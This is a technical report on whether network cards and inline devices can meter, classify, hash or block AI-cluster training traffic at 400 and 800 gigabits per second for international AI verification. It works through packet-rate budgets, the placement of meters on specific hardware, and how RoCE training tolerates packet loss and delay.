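# Can network cards count, classify or block AI training traffic at 400 and 800 gigabits per second without slowing the training?

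## What governance metering asks of an AI network

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of chips, which exchange data over a network throughout training. Governance metering means measuring or limiting that traffic so that an outside party can check what the chips are doing. The operator runs the cluster, and the verifier, which could be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival government, checks the operator's claims. The meter could be a set of rules on the servers' existing network cards or a separate device on the cables. Either must keep up with the network links, which now run at 400 or 800 gigabits per second in large AI clusters.

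Much of the interest in governance metering comes from people who expect governments to negotiate limits on AI. Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification can give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its safety commitments. The tools are not ready. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that if governments agreed now to stop training, they would probably have to switch off the data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites; working verification technology would allow the data centers to reopen. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips but gives no throughput figures. Its example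 of a checkable claim is that a cluster is running existing models and not training new ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of a governance meter on traffic between AI servers at 400 gigabits per second or more, so the evidence has to come from measurements of the same hardware doing similar work.

### One gradient exchange, step by step

During training, a chip runs examples through the model and computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, would affect the error. In data parallelism, a common way to divide the work, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The chips must then add up their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case, a model of about 128 million parameters on eight graphics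 processors (GPUs). At two bytes per value, its gradient is 256 megabytes.

Adding up the gradients is a collective, an operation in which many chips exchange or sum data and all wait for the slowest transfer. This particular collective is an AllReduce. In its ring version each GPU deals only with its two neighbors. It cuts its gradient into eight chunks of 32 megabytes, sends one chunk to the next GPU, adds the chunk that arrives from the previous GPU to its own numbers, and repeats. After seven rounds each GPU holds one fully summed chunk, and seven more rounds carry the summed chunks to everyone. With *p* GPUs and a gradient of *M* bytes, each GPU sends

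2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

bytes, which here is 448 megabytes. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so by calculation the exchange takes at least 9 milliseconds.

Suppose the eight GPUs sit in eight different servers. A 32-megabyte chunk starts in the sending GPU's memory. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, divides the data into slices so that sending and adding can overlap, according to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026). For each transfer, software posts a request to a send queue, and the network card fetches the data directly from GPU memory. In this method, called remote direct memory access (RDMA), network cards move data between the memories of two machines without using their CPUs. *RDMACell* (2026) explains that the request also bypasses the operating system. Each end of an RDMA connection has a send queue and a receive queue, together called a queue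 pair. Every packet's header carries the number of the destination queue pair.

The card cuts the 32-megabyte chunk into about 7,800 packets, each carrying 4,096 bytes of data. On Ethernet networks the card uses RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), whose current version wraps each packet in the UDP and IP headers of ordinary internet traffic so that standard switches can forward it. A switch reads the address and sends the packet out of the matching port. If too many senders converge on one port, the switch's buffer fills up. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms that ByteDance uses together to handle this. DCQCN makes the cards send more slowly when they receive signs of congestion, and Priority Flow Control pauses a whole class of traffic on a link before a buffer overflows.

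The receiving card looks up the queue pair, checks that no packet is missing and writes the data into its GPU's memory. It acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender retransmits any lost packets. The GPU then adds the received numbers to its own, and the next round can start.

An ordinary packet counter in the server's operating system would record none of this traffic, because the data never passes through the operating system. Proposals therefore place meters at the network card or on the cable beyond it.

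The timing of the traffic also matters. Avesani and colleagues, citing a description of Meta's production network, report few connections and bursts that last milliseconds. The data rate can approach the link's full capacity during a burst, then fall to little or nothing while the GPUs compute. A meter sized only for the average load could therefore fail many times a minute. A training step also typically involves hundreds of collective calls, so small delays can add up. Because the GPUs wait for each other, a few lost packets can hold up a whole step, a problem that *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) aims to reduce.

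Network engineers call traffic between servers in a cluster east-west. Traffic between the cluster and the outside, such as incoming training data and outgoing answers to users, is north-south. Gradients travel east-west, where the links are fastest and training is most easily disturbed.

### What is inside the card

A basic network card does little more than pass packets between a cable and a server's memory. A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processors and operating system. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual layout, in which a small hardware switch steers packets to specialized engines while general-purpose cores handle control tasks. NVIDIA sells its BlueField-3 both as a DPU, for running a data center's storage, security and management, and as a SuperNIC, the company's name for a card built for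 RDMA traffic between AI servers.

Every packet that enters or leaves a BlueField card crosses the eSwitch, a hardware pipeline that compares the packet's header with a table of match-action rules. Each rule consists of a header pattern and an action for packets that match it. The hardware can forward these packets, count them, limit their rate or drop them. A flow counter attached to a rule records how many packets and bytes matched.

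RDMA packets also pass through a transport engine, a fixed-function circuit that builds the packets, numbers them and handles acknowledgments. Other fixed-function engines encrypt and decrypt packets, but only on connections with encryption turned on.

The remaining parts are programmable, but most packets never reach them. The datapath accelerator, or DPA, is a set of small cores beside the packet pipeline. The Arm cores, 8 or 16 of them in a BlueField-3, are general-purpose processors that run Linux. Both can run any metering program an engineer writes, but they see only the packets that a rule sends them and can handle only as many as their processing speed allows. Feasibility therefore depends largely on where the metering runs. Counting packets in the eSwitch adds little work to a lookup that the hardware already performs, while a program on the Arm cores takes packets off the fast path.

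Vendors often blur this difference. In its BlueField-3 user guide, NVIDIA calls the card a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer" and says it may detect and block malicious activity at wire speed. The guide gives no measurement for this claim and does not specify which part of the card would do the detecting.

The isolation that NVIDIA advertises has some value for a verifier. The operator controls the software on its servers and could easily falsify a meter that ran there, whereas someone else could in principle control a card with its own operating system. But the operator also owns the card and keeps it in its own building. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a verification workshop saw a trade-off between programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, and FPGAs (chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure),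 which have better security properties.

### What a verifier would do with the data

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, place network taps within a larger scheme. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They also divide the verifier's job into four subgoals:

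- **1.A:** the operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims
- **1.B:** the declared models, data and code have the required properties, for instance that they pass a safety test
- **2.A:** known data centers are doing no large undeclared work
- **2.B:** nobody has a hidden data center

Network traffic analysis serves subgoals 1.A and 2.A. The tap layer depends on additional mechanisms for the other two, since traffic logs cannot reveal undeclared buildings.

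In Baker and colleagues' protocol, tamper-evident devices vetted by both sides log random samples of the data passing between parts of the cluster, including the small programs, or kernels, that the GPUs execute. The verifier re-runs some of the kernels on computers that both sides trust, then checks whether the logs fit the declared code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this last check an unsolved problem. Encryption between chips would also prevent the devices from reading the data unless the operator shared the keys under controlled conditions.

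Choosing where to put the taps is difficult. A tap close to the chip could capture traffic to memory or to neighboring GPUs, but those connections run at terabytes per second and use proprietary technology that someone would have to modify or replace. At the level of the server or above, Baker and colleagues estimate rates on the order of 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) per second, and the specifications are more open. But taps farther from the chip capture a smaller portion of the communication, and the researchers think these taps may work better as a supplement to re-running parts of a workload than as a guarantee on their own.

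A meter on the network card could miss most of the training traffic in the 12-layer example model from *The Life of a Token*. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the computation inside each layer and synchronize about 50 megabytes four times per layer. Operators usually keep this traffic off the network card by using dedicated links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which connect GPUs within one server or, in some newer systems, across a whole rack. For the example model, this traffic comes to about 4.8 gigabytes over the two batches in one training step. The single gradient that may cross the network is 256 megabytes, or about 5 percent of the combined total. The model is tiny and the proportions vary with the design, so the figure is only an illustration.

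Still, a large run cannot easily do without the 5 percent. Once a training job outgrows the group of GPUs that NVLink connects, some of its traffic has to pass through the network cards. A job that fits inside one group could run without leaving any trace on the cards, so a rule about small training runs would need a different tool.

### The ladder of metering tasks

"Metering" covers tasks that differ greatly in what they demand of the hardware, and it helps to think of them as a ladder.

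The least demanding task is **counting** bytes and packets on a link. If the operator of the eight-GPU cluster declares a run of 10,000 steps, each card should send about 4.5 terabytes, plus a few percent for headers. A much larger total would mean that the declaration is wrong or that something else is running. The operator can pad the traffic with dummy data but cannot lower an accurate count, so the total puts an upper limit on what any hidden job sent over that link. Frequent readings also show how the traffic varies over time. Baker and colleagues list this pattern of input and output bandwidth, alongside power draw, among the physical signatures that a verifier could compare with a declared workload.

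The next task is **classifying** packets by their headers. RoCE headers contain the addresses of sender and receiver, the type of operation and the number of the destination queue pair. A verifier could use these to work out which servers exchange data, how large the groups are, and how the traffic divides between storage and collectives. That would be enough to test a claim that two halves of a cluster are running separate jobs, but it would not show what the packets contain, and an operator with something to hide can rearrange its communication. Baker and colleagues consider classifying workloads from high-level measurements too coarse to complete any of their subgoals on its own, though useful as a supplement.

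**Inspecting or hashing payloads** takes much more processing than reading headers, because the device must process every byte it checks. Inspection means reading the contents, or a sample of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. With hashes on file, a verifier can later ask the operator for the original data, confirm that it matches, and re-run the computation, without holding the operator's secrets in the meantime. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes such a system for north-south links and suggests that taps on east-west links could add another defense by capturing the numbers used in the computation itself.

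The highest level is **gating**, which means delaying, limiting or dropping traffic that breaks a rule. It lets the verifier prevent violations as well as collect evidence of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), for example, proposes giving a group of chips enough outside bandwidth to answer users but too little to join a larger training run. Gating is also riskier than counting, because a fault can stop a legal training run rather than just produce a wrong number. A hostile party that gains control of the gate can also stop training on purpose.

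The rungs are ordered by what the verifier gains, and the processing required does not always rise with them. Dropping a packet because of its address takes the same table lookup as counting it. Hashing is one rung below dropping but takes far more processing.

To block traffic, a verifier needs an inline device, one that every packet must pass through. A tap can count, classify or hash traffic without interfering with the original packets, but it cannot block them because it receives only a copy. A network card is already inline, so using it as a meter adds no new device to the path, though the metering may compete with the training job for the card's resources.

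### What would count as success

Cankaya and colleagues ask that their gateway add as little latency as possible. This is a sensible design aim, but it sets no limit to test against. A usable definition of feasibility has three parts, and a meter must satisfy all three at once.

The meter must keep up with the link. The test is whether goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives excluding retransmissions, is the same with the meter on as with it off. This must hold in both directions at once, during full-rate bursts, and for the mix of packet sizes the job actually sends.

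The meter must lose no packets. If an inline device drops one, training has to wait while it is retransmitted. A tap that drops a copy doesn't affect training, but it leaves a gap in the verifier's record, possibly when traffic is heaviest, which is when an operator would most want a gap. If the two sides have agreed on sampling, the meter must capture the whole agreed sample.

Finally, it must slow training by less than an agreed amount. If *T*₀ is the average time for a training step without the meter and *T*₁ the time with it, the slowdown is

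(*T*₁ − *T*₀) / *T*₀

and the operator and verifier have to settle the limit before anyone runs the test. At a limit of 1 percent, a cluster of 10,000 chips could lose up to the output of 100. The measure is step time and not packet delay because the relation between them is loose. A delay that falls while the GPUs are busy computing may cost nothing, and the same delay on the one transfer that all the other chips are waiting for lengthens the step for the entire cluster.

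## Working out the packet and processing budget

Whether a meter can keep up with a link depends on how many packets arrive each second and how much work the meter does on each one. The packet rate is easy to calculate, but the work per packet is harder to estimate because a network card has several processing parts with very different speeds.

### Packets per second

A RoCE packet with 4,096 bytes of data takes up about 4,178 bytes of a link's capacity. The Ethernet, IP, UDP and RDMA headers come to 54 bytes and two checksums add 8. Ethernet also puts a start signal before every packet and a gap after it, which together cost as much time as another 20 bytes. On a link of *L* bits per second, packets with *D* bytes of data can therefore arrive at a rate of

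*L* / (8 × (*D* + 82))

If each packet takes up about 4,200 bytes on the wire, a full 400-gigabit-per-second link carries about 12 million packets per second (Mpps), or one every 84 nanoseconds. A full 800-gigabit-per-second link carries about 24 Mpps, or one every 42 nanoseconds.

The operator can choose the packet size, within limits. RoCE takes its packet format from InfiniBand, an older network technology built for RDMA. NVIDIA (2025) lists InfiniBand data sizes from 256 to 4,096 bytes in the datasheet for its ConnectX-8 card. On an Ethernet network that allows only the standard 1,500 bytes per packet, RoCE is limited to 1,024 bytes of data per packet. The figures below are calculations for one direction of a link.

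| Packet | Bytes on the link | Share left for data | Rate at 400 Gb/s | Rate at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes of data | 4,178 | 98% | 12 Mpps (84 ns each) | 24 Mpps (42 ns) |
| 1,024 bytes of data | 1,106 | 93% | 45 Mpps (22 ns) | 90 Mpps (11 ns) |
| 256 bytes of data | 338 | 76% | 148 Mpps (6.8 ns) | 296 Mpps (3.4 ns) |
| Smallest Ethernet frame (64 bytes) | 84 | almost none | 595 Mpps (1.7 ns) | 1,190 Mpps (0.8 ns) |

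In a ring AllReduce, every card sends and receives at full speed simultaneously, which doubles the 4,096-byte figures to 24 and 48 Mpps. Acknowledgments add only 86 bytes each to the link, but a meter that reads headers does as much work for an acknowledgment as for a full data packet. If the receiving card acknowledged every packet separately, the meter would have to process about 47 Mpps on a 400-gigabit link and 94 Mpps on an 800-gigabit one. Cards can acknowledge several packets at a time, so the real load should be lower.

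Packets arrive 84 nanoseconds apart, but each can spend longer than that inside the meter. A hardware pipeline can take in a new packet while earlier ones are still moving through its later stages. Alternatively, processor cores can share the load. With 16 cores, each core has 16 × 84 nanoseconds, or 1.3 microseconds, per packet. At 2 gigahertz, that is roughly 2,700 clock cycles, enough for a modest program. In a flood of the smallest frames, each core would have 54 cycles per packet, and a single read from main memory often takes longer than that.

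A buffer helps little if the meter is slightly slower than the link. In the eight-GPU example, each card sends 448 megabytes in about 9 milliseconds, so a meter running at 90 percent of the link's speed would have a backlog of about 45 megabytes by the end.

### Why AI traffic is easier than the usual test

Testers often stress network cards with floods of very small packets, like those attackers use to overwhelm servers. A link full of 4,096-byte RoCE packets carries about one-fiftieth as many packets as a link full of the smallest frames, so counting, classifying and dropping packets by their headers takes about one-fiftieth as much work. Hashing the contents gets no easier, because a full 400-gigabit link delivers nearly 50 gigabytes of data per second whatever the packet size.

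Makers' own figures suggest that network cards have capacity to spare when packets are large. AMD's *High-Performance Front-End Networking* reports that its Salina DPU, running inline in AMD's own tests, reached 117 Mpps and 782 gigabits per second, or 100 Mpps and 767 gigabits per second with encryption on. Two 400-gigabit ports generated the test traffic, so the 782 gigabits probably count both directions of one 400-gigabit link. Such a link carries at most 47 Mpps of large packets and acknowledgments, well under 117. It would also fit under the 80 Mpps that AMD quotes as NVIDIA's published figure for BlueField-3, though that figure comes from a 2021 conference presentation and was chosen for comparison by a competitor.

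The margin depends on the operator's cooperation. At 782 gigabits per second and 117 Mpps, the average packet is about 840 bytes. With a smaller average, the card reaches its packet-rate limit before the link is full. An operator who switched to packets with 256 bytes of data could send 148 Mpps in one direction alone, while still using 76 percent of the link for data. An inline meter with Salina's limits would then slow the operator's traffic, while a tap with the same limits would miss packets, which is worse for the verifier. The operator and verifier could agree on a minimum average packet size, but the meter would still need a reliable packet count to show when the operator broke the agreement.

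### A model of where the work can run

A card's advertised packet rate applies only to the work its maker tested. For other programs, a designer has to decide which part of the card should do each task. *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge those choices before anyone writes the code. Their model, ZRAM, treats a programmable network card as a set of processing zones joined by channels. On a BlueField-3 the zones are the eSwitch, the DPA, the Arm cores and the server's own processor.

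The designer splits the program into tasks and assigns each task to a zone. For every task the designer states the operation, the size of its tables, the number of bits it reads and writes per packet, and the share of all packets that reach it. ZRAM then applies three checks:

- **Capability:** the zone must support the operation. The eSwitch, for instance, cannot run an arbitrary program.
- **Roofline:** each zone and channel must be fast enough for the load.
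- **Capacity:** the tables must fit in the zone's memory.

For one task, the roofline check is

*ρ* × *R* × *s* ≤ *B*

where *ρ* is the share of packets that reach the task, *R* the packet rate of the link, *s* the bits that the task reads and writes for each packet, and *B* the zone's memory bandwidth. If a zone runs several tasks, the designer adds up their loads. For a channel, *s* becomes the number of bits that cross it per packet. A task that must handle its packets strictly one after another can use only a single core or thread, so *B* shrinks to that thread's share.

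Chang and colleagues' main example is a detector for denial-of-service attacks. The eSwitch measures the traffic to each protected address and passes packets to the DPA only when the rate looks suspicious. The DPA then reads and writes about 168 bytes (1,344 bits) per packet. At 400 gigabits per second, the smallest frames arrive at 595 million per second, so processing every packet would need about 800 gigabits per second of memory bandwidth. The DPA has 200 gigabits per second if its tables fit in its fast cache, which is enough for a quarter of the packets, but only 8 if they don't, which is enough for 1 percent.

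With 4,096-byte RoCE packets, the same work needs only 16 gigabits per second. The DPA's cached memory could handle every packet and still be more than 90 percent idle. The BlueField-3 figures show that getting the packets to the DPA is harder.

| Part or channel of BlueField-3 | Bandwidth (Gb/s) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| eSwitch | 400 | NVIDIA presentation |
| DPA, tables within its 1.5 MB cache | 200 | Earlier benchmark |
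| DPA, tables outside the cache | 8 | Earlier benchmark |
| Arm cores, all 16 together | 610 | Chang and colleagues' measurement |
| eSwitch to DPA | 44 | Chang and colleagues' measurement |
| DPA to eSwitch | 100 | Earlier benchmark |
| Between DPA and Arm cores, each way | 200 | Earlier benchmark |
| Between eSwitch and Arm cores, each way | 400 | Assumption |
| Between eSwitch and server, each way | 400 | Assumption |

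NVIDIA's Idan Burstein gave the presentation in 2021, and the benchmark is a 2024 study by Xuzheng Chen and colleagues. Chang and colleagues found no public benchmark for the channels marked as assumptions, so they used the link speed as an upper limit. Their table marks its figure of 8 gigabytes for the eSwitch's memory as a measurement, but they explain that they estimated it from the driver's limits of 8 million rules, each with about 16 table entries of 64 bytes.

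A meter in Linux would depend on the assumed 400 gigabits per second between the eSwitch and the Arm cores. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) explains that the detour to these cores also takes time, but ZRAM covers only bandwidth, so it cannot be used to predict how much a meter would delay a packet.

Chang and colleagues have also not yet compared ZRAM's predictions with a real BlueField-3. The model covers one program running alone, although all programs on the DPA share the same cache. The roofline check covers memory traffic but not arithmetic, so software that computes a lot on each byte, such as a hash, could pass the check and still be too slow. The model also has no separate limit on packets per second. It lets the eSwitch handle 595 Mpps, more than seven times the 80 Mpps that AMD quotes for the card. AI traffic with large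 packets stays below both numbers, so the missing limit matters less for metering than for the attack detector. ZRAM is most useful for ruling designs out, and a design that passes still needs a test on the card.

### A worked example: one record per queue pair

Suppose a verifier wants to know how much data each RDMA connection carries and when it was last active. A metering program could keep a 16-byte record for each queue pair: 4 bytes to identify the pair, 8 for the running total of data and 4 for the time of the latest packet. The following calculation assumes it runs on the DPA of a BlueField-3 with a 400-gigabit link.

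The DPA can do this work because it runs general-purpose code, and it has enough memory. Chang and colleagues report 1 gigabyte, which holds about 60 million records. The 1.5-megabyte cache holds about 94,000 records.

For each packet, the program reads 54 bytes of headers, reads the 16-byte record and writes it back, for a total of 86 bytes, or 688 bits. At 12 Mpps this takes 8.2 gigabits per second of memory bandwidth. The DPA has 200 gigabits per second when it works from cache, so this would use 4 percent of it. Outside the cache it has 8, which is slightly too little. With traffic in both directions and an acknowledgment for every packet, the load rises to 32 gigabits per second, which is 16 percent of the cached bandwidth but four times the uncached bandwidth.

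Meeting the processing budget therefore depends on keeping the records in the cache. An ordinary training job's records should fit, since a thousand queue pairs need only 16 kilobytes. An operator could try to overload the meter by spreading traffic over more than 94,000 queue pairs. The hardware may well allow this, because NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 datasheet lists 16 million "I/O channels". If each were a queue pair, the records would fill 256 megabytes.

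Having too few connections is also a problem because it can overload individual threads. The DPA reaches 200 gigabits per second only when all 256 of its threads are working, so each thread handles about 0.8 gigabits per second. If one queue pair carried all the link's traffic and one thread kept its record, that thread would need to handle 8.2 gigabits per second. The traffic would have to be spread evenly over at least 11 queue pairs, each with its own thread. Or every thread could keep its own copy of each record, and the program could add up the copies later. Each queue pair would then take up 4 kilobytes, and the cache would have room for about 370 of them. A designer would have to address this early because training traffic tends to run over a few heavily loaded connections.

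The design then fails because the channel from the eSwitch to the DPA carries only 44 gigabits per second, and copying every packet needs about 400. If the DPA also had to send the packets onward, the return channel would limit it to 100. The eSwitch could instead copy only one packet in ten and forward the originals as usual, though a sample would give estimates instead of exact totals. Another option is to put the receiving buffers in the Arm cores' memory, where Chang and colleagues note that packets can arrive at the full link rate. The DPA would then fetch just the headers, which needs about 5 gigabits per second over a channel that carries 200.

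But the simplest solution is to move most of the work back to the eSwitch. If its rules can match the queue pair number, it can count each connection's packets and bytes without sending anything to the DPA. By Chang and colleagues' estimate of 16 table entries per rule, 94,000 rules would take about 96 megabytes, or 1 percent of the eSwitch's memory. The DPA would then only have to track the times of the latest packets, and a sample may be enough for that.

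### Choosing where to meter

A verifier could place the meter in the network cards that carry east-west traffic, in the DPUs that carry north-south traffic, or in a separate device on the cable. Most of this hardware now exists at 400 gigabits per second, and some at 800. The speeds below come from the makers' specifications. P4 is a programming language for packet-processing hardware.

| Device | Maker | Fastest Ethernet port | Parts useful for metering |
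|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-8 | NVIDIA | 400 Gb/s | Match-action tables |
| ConnectX-9 | NVIDIA | 800 Gb/s | Match-action tables |
| BlueField-3 | NVIDIA | 400 Gb/s | eSwitch, DPA, 8 or 16 Arm cores |
| BlueField-4 | NVIDIA | 800 Gb/s | Packet steering, DPA, 64 Arm cores |
| Vulcano 800 | AMD | 800 Gb/s | P4 pipeline |
| Salina | AMD | 400 Gb/s (two ports) | P4 pipeline, 16 Arm cores |
| IPU E2200 | Intel | 400 Gb/s | P4 pipeline, up to 24 Arm cores |

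A card's advertised speed may not be available over Ethernet or on every model. NVIDIA advertises ConnectX-8 as an 800-gigabit-per-second card, but the fastest Ethernet standard in its manual is 400 gigabits, and a single 800-gigabit port requires InfiniBand. DPDK's *NVIDIA MLX5 Ethernet Driver*, a guide from an open-source project for fast packet processing, lists the card's total bandwidth as 400 gigabits. According to NVIDIA, the ConnectX-9 C9180 has one 800-gigabit Ethernet port, while other ConnectX-9 models have two ports of 400 or 200 gigabits each.

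**Cards on the east-west links** handle the gradients and are already inline, so they are the natural place to look for training, but there are many of them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU* reports NVIDIA's figure of 1.6 terabits per second of ConnectX-9 networking per GPU, equal to two 800-gigabit links. AMD offers up to three Vulcano cards per GPU, totaling 2.4 terabits per second. A rack of 72 GPUs would then have 144 or 216 links to meter. Each card meters only its own traffic, so the load on each meter stays at the 24 Mpps each way calculated above, plus acknowledgments.

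A bigger difficulty is who controls the rules. ConnectX cards have match-action tables, but among NVIDIA's cards, DPDK lists general-purpose processors only for BlueField. Software on the operator's server would normally set the rules on a ConnectX. The SuperNIC version of BlueField-3 has its own Arm cores, which could set the rules independently of the server. NVIDIA says its ASTRA feature extends BlueField-4's security and management functions to ConnectX-9 cards in some newer systems. A verifier might be able to use ASTRA to install counting rules and protect them from the server's software, but the datasheet does not mention this use.

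**DPUs on the north-south links** are easier to work with. They have more processing power, and because the gradients take another route, a short delay there is less likely to hold up a training step. But this also means a meter there suits only rules about what enters and leaves the cluster, such as Scher and Thiergart's proposed bandwidth limit. AMD markets Salina for this "front-end" network and lists metering, rate control and per-packet flow records among its uses. Intel's similar card, the E2200, has hardware stages for matching headers and metering in its packet pipeline (Fleming, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Intel IPU E2200*), and a separate traffic shaper that can hold each packet until a set departure time. Intel's earlier adapter, the E2100, is limited to 200 gigabits per second.

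NVIDIA already markets BlueField-4 as a way to monitor AI clusters. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) quotes the company's Gilad Shainer describing security engines that work outside the main data path and collect telemetry from memory and storage, but it gives no packet rates. BlueField-4 has far more powerful Arm cores than BlueField-3, but its DPA still has 256 threads, while its link is twice as fast. Unless each thread is faster, a DPA program will have half as much time per packet.

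**A separate inline box** is attractive because the verifier could supply it, seal it and keep it outside the server. Suitable hardware exists at 400 gigabits per second. In what AMD calls "bump-in-the-wire" mode, a Salina card sits between an ordinary network card and the switch, draws only power from the server and needs no driver there. Fleming and colleagues show a comparable "headless" mode for Intel's card, in which it runs without a host computer. The drawback is that every link needs another device, which adds delay and could fail.

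When an 800-gigabit link is busy in both directions, the box receives 1,600 gigabits per second, half through the port facing the server and half through the port facing the switch. ConnectX-9, BlueField-4 and Vulcano each have a total bandwidth of 800 gigabits per second, so any of them could serve as the box on a 400-gigabit link but not on an 800-gigabit one. A tap has the same problem because its recorder receives a copy of the traffic in each direction.

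Larger appliances combine several chips. AMD describes one at a cloud provider that joins a Broadcom Trident4 switch chip to AMD DPUs. The appliance handles 800 gigabits per second, and each DPU forwards 400 gigabits and 70 million packets per second. But in its brief, AMD recommends appliances of this general kind where bandwidth and latency requirements are less strict, or where only part of the traffic needs checking. East-west training traffic generally meets neither condition.

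The cluster's switches are another option, since they already read the header of every packet they forward. A Broadcom switch included in an AMD cost comparison has 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second, and would handle about 3 billion packets per second if large packets arrived on every port at full speed. In ZRAM's terms, a programmable switch chip is a single zone that every packet crosses at the full link rate. This design suits simple counting. Anything that does not fit into the pipeline has to go to another device, which is why the cloud provider paired its switch chip with DPUs. As with the network cards, the verifier would still need a way to check that the operator had not removed or changed the counting rules.

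## How much loss, delay and jitter a training job tolerates

A meter with enough processing power for its link can still slow training. It may drop packets, delay them, delay some more than others (jitter), or release them in the wrong order. The harm depends on how the network cards respond, and classic RoCE, the version most AI clusters on Ethernet have used, handles several of these faults poorly.

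### How classic RoCE reacts to trouble

Suppose seven servers all send to the same server at full speed, and packets pile up in the last switch before it. As the queue grows, the switch marks the headers of some packets using explicit congestion notification (ECN). When a marked packet arrives, the receiving card sends a short notification back to the sender. The sender's rate control, DCQCN, then lowers the rate of the queue pair that sent the packet and raises it again once the notifications stop.

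If the queue keeps growing, the switch uses Priority Flow Control (PFC) to send a pause frame up each incoming link. The device at the other end finishes its current packet, then holds all traffic of the same priority class until the pause ends. If that device is another switch, its own buffer fills and it pauses its neighbors. Congestion spreads backward from the busy port and also stops packets bound for other ports.

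Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, measured this damage on a small 400-gigabit test network. While seven servers sent to one, another connection ran to an idle server in the same rack. With PFC alone, that connection got only 30 to 100 gigabits per second. DCQCN reduced its throughput loss to about 25 percent when each connection used one queue pair. With eight queue pairs, the average loss was smaller, but the rate fell to 100 gigabits per second in some one-second intervals.

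DCQCN is also hard to tune. In a test with up to 15 senders, the default settings kept the busy link full but relied on pause frames once about ten connections were active. A stricter profile kept the queue under control but sometimes left the link idle, which reduced its throughput by about 10 percent. The strictest profile reduced throughput by 20 percent.

NVIDIA engineers contributed to that paper, but opinions on PFC differ within the company. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA Ethernet system that keeps PFC. The paper reports no runaway spread of pauses in more than two years of production use. The system's own rate control slows the senders before pauses can spread, and a watchdog intervenes if this fails.

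An inline meter could itself cause congestion if it accepts packets more slowly than they arrive. Khashab and colleagues explain that a slow receiver first fills the buffers in its own card and then those in the network. A slow meter would do the same. It would have to either drop packets or send pause frames, which prevent loss but may slow down servers that have no connection to the metered one.

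A lost packet triggers go-back-N recovery because the receiver accepts packets only in order. If packet 500 goes missing, the receiver discards 501 and everything after it, and sends a negative acknowledgment for packet 500. By the time this arrives, the sender has sent many more packets, which it must resend along with packet 500.

The cards also treat a packet that arrives out of order as a loss, according to *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (Prasanna, 2026). A meter that shares its work among processor cores can reorder packets, because those on a lightly loaded core can overtake those on a busy one. It would have to put each connection's packets back in order before releasing them.

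### What a lost packet costs

A simple formula estimates the cost of go-back-N. Let *p* be the share of packets that go missing, and *W* the number of packets in flight, meaning those that the sender has sent but the receiver has not yet acknowledged. Each loss forces the sender to repeat about *W* packets, so it takes on average 1 + *pW* transmissions to deliver one packet. As a share of the link's normal throughput,

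goodput = 1 / (1 + *pW*)

Prasanna applies this formula to links between distant data centers. At 400 gigabits per second and a round trip of 56 milliseconds, about 311,000 packets of 9,000 bytes are in flight. The formula gives a goodput of 76 percent with one loss per million packets and 24 percent with one per 100,000. Prasanna's table has the same values, but they come from the same formula, so the match confirms only the arithmetic.

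Inside a data center, *W* is much smaller. With a round trip of 10 microseconds, a 400-gigabit link has 500,000 bytes in flight, or about 122 packets with 4,096 bytes of data. An 800-gigabit link has about 244. The formula then gives these values:

| Share of packets lost | Goodput at 400 Gb/s | Goodput at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
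| 1 in 10,000 | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 29% |

The formula counts only the time spent resending packets. It leaves out the time a sender spends waiting and any cut congestion control makes to its rate. Its estimate that a meter on a 400-gigabit link could lose one packet in 12,000 and reduce throughput by only 1 percent is therefore too optimistic.

*A 40 Gbit/s FPGA-based RoCEv2 transport for detector readout* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured go-back-N between a programmable chip and an NVIDIA ConnectX-5 card, over a link so short that only about 4.7 packets were in flight. For one loss in 1,000 packets, the formula predicts a goodput of 99.5 percent, but the measured value was 77 percent. For one in 100, it predicts 95.5 percent, but the measured value was 13 percent. At one loss in 1,000, repeated packets made up only about 0.4 percent of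 the data, so nearly all the shortfall came from stalls during recovery. Each loss took up about 5 microseconds of sending time when losses were rare, but 66 microseconds at one in 1,000. The experimental sender resent data at only about 28 percent of the link's speed, so a commercial card may recover faster.

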